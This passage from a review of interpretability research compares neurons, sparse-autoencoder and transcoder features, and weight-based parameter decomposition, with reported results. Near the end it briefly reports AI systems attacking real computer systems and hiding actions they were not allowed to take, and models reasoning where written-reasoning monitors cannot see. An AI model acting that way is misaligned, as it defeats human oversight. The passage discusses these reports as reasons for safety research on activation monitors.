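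There is also some evidence from older image models against using neurons as features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares neurons in AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations. AlexNet dates from 2012, though, and Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 suggest that architecture strongly affects how readable neurons are.

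The choice of text can change the answer even within one model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the main reason to interpret a model is to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so descriptions of neurons should work on unfamiliar inputs. It suggests testing them on inputs such as random patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, nonsense text, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

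This is a reasonable objection to any claim based on averages over ordinary text. A neuron that responds to one thing in news articles and encyclopedias may respond to something else in a jailbreak, and the difference would barely change the average. Transcoders have the same weakness, and they also make larger reconstruction errors on unusual prompts. Neuron activations are still exact on those prompts, so a bad description is easier to detect and correct.

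### Rewriting a network neuron by neuron

Using neurons as the features introduces no approximation error, so the activations need no error terms. Because the description is the network itself, it responds to changes exactly as the network does. Errors arise only when researchers shorten the description, for example by dropping weak neurons or replacing a neuron's formula with a sentence about what it detects.

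The connections between neurons are also exact, but there are too many of them. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each. Every neuron can write to both the gate and the other weighted sum of every neuron in later layers, which gives about 204 billion direct virtual weights, around 25 times the model's parameter count. These connections all pass through a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so many are probably interference weights, even if the neurons themselves are easy to interpret.

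The number of inputs that matter to a neuron is still unclear. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 most influential neurons for the verb task and removed the weakest connections between them. They needed to keep about 100,000 connections to retain just over 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb. That is roughly 100 connections per neuron for a simple grammatical choice, although the same neuron at two positions in a sentence counts as two.

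The inputs to a gated neuron also interact. While the gate is wide open, the activation is close to gu, so the inputs interact only in pairs, with fixed coefficients. A neuron with 100 inputs then has 5,050 terms, including the squares. But this approximation fails when a change closes the gate. If u = 3 and g falls from 3 to −3, gu is −9, while the neuron's actual activation is −0.43. So even if we know exactly what a neuron means when it is active, predicting whether it will be active raises the same difficulty as ReLU.

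The modes that Tigges and colleagues found may help here. If most of a neuron's strong activations come from one recurring combination of earlier neurons, a short rule about that combination could replace a long list of pairs. The rule would also have to cover the inputs that keep the neuron off, which can be missed by studying only its strong activations.

A layer may be hard to understand even if each of its neurons is easy to understand. This was true of the 14 neurons that computed 28 ANDs, where the ANDs were visible only in averages. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) doubts that trained language models work like this. She expects compression in the residual stream, where it is needed much more, and argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much noise, which would probably not be worth correcting. But neurons can also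 work together without superposition, as they do in the network for modular addition.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for principled ways to group them. However, treating the neurons in a group as interchangeable would reintroduce the kind of approximation that using single neurons avoids.

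## Doubts about a complete list of features, and decomposing weights instead

Researchers usually assume that a network's computation consists of features acting on other features, whether they use neurons, SAE features or transcoder features as units. This is a much stronger claim than that networks have features, because a network could represent many things as directions and still perform part of its computation in a way that no list of directions would explain.

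### The strong feature hypothesis

In a 2024 essay, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team separated several claims that researchers often treat as one. The weakest is that networks represent some intermediate results as directions. A stronger one is that the whole computation works on such directions. Many researchers also assume that people can understand each direction by itself. If all of this were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network. The author called this view the strong feature hypothesis, and accepted the weakest claim but doubted the rest.

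One reason is that a useful variable may not correspond to anything in the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. The counter's function is simple, but someone who looked only at which inputs made it high would struggle to work it out. Researchers usually label features this way, by reading the text that activates them.

Another objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a chess program has an internal representation of the board. Choosing a move from that representation is nearly the same problem as choosing one from the real board. If each step of the choice relied on a further representation, the explanation would never end, so at some point the program must respond correctly without one. It may move knights correctly because of many small heuristics, without any feature for the rule about knights. Similarly, finding a feature for Arabic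 text doesn't explain how a network recognises Arabic. The feature might detect only letters of the alphabet, or it might also depend on grammar.

The strongest reply is that anything that affects an MLP layer has to do so through directions, because each neuron receives a weighted sum, which measures its input along one direction. Experiments also provide good evidence that particular directions matter. For example, researchers have made a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge by strengthening one feature, and have controlled whether models refuse requests by changing one direction. On this view, the knight heuristics are more features that researchers haven't found yet.

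The reply is right about what a layer can read, but that isn't enough to support the strong hypothesis. The neurons' weight vectors already give a complete description in terms of directions, though not every direction necessarily means something by itself, and the description may not be short. The essay's author also expected that large enough dictionaries would converge on one true set of features if networks had one, but knew of no evidence that they do. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of transcoders later found only partial convergence.

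In a later review, the author concluded that the essay should have called the hypothesis wrong, because the problem of endless explanation probably always ruled out versions in which every feature has a clear meaning. The idea that networks compute mainly with directions people may not be able to interpret seemed more defensible to the author, but still doubtful.

### Features that need several dimensions

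Even a clearly meaningful feature may not be a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped SAE features with similar directions and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some of these reconstructions formed circles, with the days of the week or months of the year in order around them.

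A circle occupies two dimensions, and the two numbers that describe a point on it, the cosine and sine of an angle, don't mean much separately. They also aren't independent, because their squares always add up to 1. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if one can't split it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. They also moved the models' activations along these circles during questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. This affected the answers, which is evidence that the models compute with the circles.

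This affects how we write one feature in terms of others. If day k has the angle a = 2πk/7, moving forward by b = 2πn/7 gives

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

These two formulas cover every day and every number of days. A dictionary with a separate feature for each day and each number of days from 0 to 6 would need a table with 49 entries to describe the same operation. The features would be easy to understand, but the rule would be hard to see in the list of connections. The formulas also contain products, so even with the right variables, a network that takes both the day and the number of days as inputs needs a nonlinearity.

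### Features that split and combine

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Others were more specific versions of features already in the smaller SAE and could replace them.

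To test whether the larger dictionaries contained basic units, researchers trained another SAE on the dictionary's directions. It split many of them into parts. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. A larger dictionary can therefore include features that a small one misses, but its entries may not be basic units.

As with the separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, the number of connections in a description therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which researchers choose. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size that suits the task, or looking for other methods.

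Adding parts together can't describe every compound, though. *PolySAE* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, which is more than the sum of "star" and "coffee". An ordinary SAE needs a separate feature for the company. PolySAE keeps the usual way of measuring feature strengths, but adds products of strengths to the reconstruction:

h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ + Σᵢⱼₖ zᵢzⱼzₖdᵢⱼₖ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and the vectors d are the directions that single features, pairs and triples add. PolySAE builds the vectors for pairs and triples from a few shared factors to keep the number of parameters manageable. The learned pair terms were almost uncorrelated with how often the two features occurred together, which suggests that they capture more than co-occurrence.

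This comes close to the original hope of building complex features from simpler ones. But it is a formula for an activation vector at one place in the network. The network may have produced the Starbucks direction in another way in an earlier layer, such as by looking up a pair of tokens, so the products may not describe a step the network performs.

### Structure that comes from the data

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that any method that decomposes activations in isolation may find features of the activations instead of features of the model. Such methods look for patterns that describe the activations concisely, but some of these patterns exist because the data contains them, whether or not the network uses them.

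For example, suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions of length 1, and every input has one colour and one shape. An SAE with six features, one for each colour and shape, reconstructs each activation with two features, each at strength 1, so the strengths sum to 2. An SAE with nine features, one for each combination such as "red circle", needs only one feature, at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the usual sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the strengths, is lower for the nine combinations.

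This comparison doesn't take into account what later layers do. If a later feature responds to anything red, the description with six features has one connection into it, while the description with nine has three, from red circles, red squares and red triangles. Having three connections wrongly suggests that the network treats these as separate things.

Experiments that change features and observe the effects can show that a network responds to a direction, but not that the direction is one of the network's own units. Changing the "red circle" feature would affect the output whether or not it was one of those units. Transcoders partly avoid this problem because they learn from a layer's outputs as well as its inputs. But Bushnaq and colleagues point out that transcoders' greater width also lets them learn computations that the original architecture couldn't perform.

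### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition looks for structure in the weights, since these are what carry out the computation. We can illustrate it with the linear layer for windows and wheels, whose weight matrix W has the rows (2, −2) and (2, −1). It is the sum of two simpler matrices:

W = (2, 3)(1, −1)ᵀ + (0, 1)(−1, 2)ᵀ

Each is a rank-one matrix, which reads its input along one direction and writes its output along another. The matrix on the left reads x₁ − x₂, the strength of windows, and writes (2, 3), one unit of car plus one unit of house. The one on the right reads 2x₂ − x₁, the strength of wheels, and writes (0, 1), one unit of car minus one unit of house. If an input contains only windows, the matrix on the right reads zero, so we can remove that matrix without changing the output.

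We could also split W by columns, into (2, 2)(1, 0)ᵀ + (−2, −1)(0, 1)ᵀ. This sum also equals W exactly, but the input (2, 1), which contains only windows, now needs both parts. If windows and wheels usually occur separately, the split by features needs fewer parts per input. A method that searches for splits with few parts per input could therefore find the two features without our specifying them in advance.

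Bushnaq and colleagues want a decomposition to meet four conditions:

- the parts add up to the network's original weights;
- each input needs as few parts as possible;
- the output stays about the same whichever of the unneeded parts are removed, in any combination;
- each part is as simple as possible.

Under the third condition, two parts can both count as needed even if removing them together changes nothing. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and the other subtracts 5. Removing only one of them would change the output by 5.

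This condition also discourages splitting one mechanism into near-copies. Suppose a decomposition contained ten such copies, each able to produce the mechanism's full output and each marked as needed in a different context. Restoring the nine copies not needed in a given context would make the output about ten times too large.

### Three versions of the method

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Each component was a set of weights for the whole network. On each batch of inputs, the method estimated how much every component affected the output, ran the network with only the highest-ranked components, and trained them to reproduce the original network's output. One of the test cases was the network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs that seemed to compute in superposition.

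Each component took up as much memory as the whole network, so the method could not scale. Christensen and Riggs (2025) note in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* that the number of active components was also fixed in advance.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses rank-one pieces of individual weight matrices, called subcomponents. A second network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input, from 0 for one that can be removed to 1 for one that is needed in full. During training, the method replaces each matrix with

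W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, where g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

The vectors v_c and u_c are the directions that subcomponent c reads from and writes to, and m_c is a random strength within the permitted range. Training penalises high importances and changes in the network's output. Christensen and Riggs used this version to recover induction, a copying mechanism, from a toy transformer, and also applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small.

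Random strengths rarely produce the most damaging combination of removals, so Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary in the 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It adjusts the strengths of unneeded subcomponents to disrupt the output as much as possible, and training has to find subcomponents for which the output stays stable under these adjustments.

VPD also penalises subcomponents that are needed for many inputs, because unrelated mechanisms can merge into a single rank-one matrix. The penalty for a subcomponent needed n times is about n·log₂(1 + n). It is about 1,530 for one subcomponent needed 200 times, but about 1,332 in total for two needed 100 times each, so training favours separating the mechanisms.

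### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and each token needed 205 of them on average.

The table shows how well the model predicted text with different selections. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

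| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The full set of subcomponents reproduces the model well, but the short description of each token is much less accurate. If the unneeded subcomponents really didn't matter, removing them would leave the loss at 2.72.

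The adversary reveals larger errors. The divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents completely change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want perfect resistance to the adversary, because it can exploit tiny amounts of noise in thousands of unused parts. But they don't know how much resistance is needed for explanations of individual inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

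VPD did better than transcoders on splitting. When the researchers increased the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above). The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is good evidence that VPD's units depend less on a size that researchers choose in advance.

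The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, and removing them had understandable effects. When the model had to close an angle bracket, removing two MLP subcomponents reduced the probability of the right answer from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model predicted other closing symbols instead. VPD also decomposed the attention layers, whereas attribution graphs usually hold attention patterns fixed. One pair of subcomponents, spread over several attention heads, made the model attend to the most recent tokens.

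Since subcomponents are parts of the real weights, researchers can edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed the direction it writes, which made the model complete them as surprised faces. A small adjustment to the same matrix did better than this edit when trained on 947 examples. The researchers had also picked a task with clearly dedicated subcomponents.

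The full decomposition is not much shorter than the original weights. Each subcomponent contains 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so 10,000 of them contain between 15 and 38 million, compared with about 28 million in the original matrices. The description is much shorter for an individual token, where 205 subcomponents contain fewer than 800,000 numbers.

### What happens at the nonlinearity

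Parameter decomposition leaves the network's activation functions in place. It splits the weights before and after the neurons, but each neuron still combines its inputs.

The car neuron ReLU(window + wheel − 1) shows how this affects which parts count as needed. Suppose one subcomponent supplies the window input and another supplies the wheel input. If only a window is present, the output is 0 with or without either subcomponent, so neither is needed. If both features are present, removing either subcomponent changes the output from 1 to 0, so both are needed. The importances therefore take the ReLU into account, unlike a decomposition of W₁ alone. But we would still have to work out that the neuron computes an AND.

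*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which presents a newer form of parameter decomposition, makes the role of the importances explicit. A subcomponent's contribution to the output of its matrix is

g_c(X) (v_c · x) u_c

where x is the vector for the current token and X contains the vectors for the whole text. The subcomponent reads a feature along v_c and writes one along u_c, while g_c determines when it takes part. This looks like a gate, but it isn't one of the original network's gates. In VPD, the importances come from a separate transformer that sees the model's activations at every layer. The original model runs without them, but anyone who wants to know which subcomponents to ignore on a new input has to rely on a second network that nobody has explained.

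Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet found the functions that connect subcomponents. The neurons make this difficult, as they do for features, because each subcomponent after the neurons takes input from many of them, and each neuron may depend on every subcomponent before it.

They give one reason to expect simpler interactions in practice. If a layer stores the location of the Eiffel Tower and also does arithmetic with months, any interaction between these two computations could cause errors, so training should keep them separate. To check this, they measured the overlap between pairs of subcomponents by multiplying how strongly both affect the same neurons by how often both are important and strongly active at the same time.

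Most pairs scored far below 1, the score of a subcomponent with itself. In the first layer, many high scores were between subcomponents that a clustering method had already grouped together, or involved a few subcomponents that overlapped with almost everything. If this pattern holds generally, researchers could study small groups instead of every combination. But the second layer had many more overlaps, which the researchers suspect may mean that its decomposition went wrong.

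This is weak evidence about the ReLU problem itself, because contributions that overlap at a neuron don't interact if its gate stays open. The measure also doesn't show how much an interaction changes the model's output. The researchers call the investigation very preliminary.

### Changing priorities

Some of the largest interpretability teams no longer treat a full decomposition as their main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the priorities of Anthropic's team had shifted substantially over the past year. The team's main focus had been a long-term effort to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now prioritizes research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

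Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Models increasingly work out answers without writing down their reasoning, so monitoring what they write may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at working this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes monitors that examine a model's activations more urgent. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigating such incidents often requires knowing what the model was considering when it acted. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect models' behaviour.

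These reasons would apply even if a complete decomposition were possible. A monitor for deception needs to detect a few relevant features reliably, and doesn't need a formula for every feature in the model.

Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that it considers directly important for making advanced AI go well and on which it can measure progress by experiment.

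Others still pursue the full aim. Bushnaq and colleagues plan to apply parameter decomposition to larger models, automate the interpretation of subcomponents and study how these interact at the neurons. Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding networks is much better than researchers had feared, because they can work directly with neurons and use AI agents to run large-scale experiments.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a recent Anthropic paper, also begins with the older hope of reading a network like a computer program. However, its rewritten model still had more helpful weights than the original model had parameters.

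*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers need a clearer account of what a computation in a network is before they can find its parts. The author first thought of circuits as things that compete to survive training, and treated where one circuit ends and another begins as a detail to settle later. The author now considers that question the central problem, and suggests looking for parts of a network that training tends to keep or discard together.
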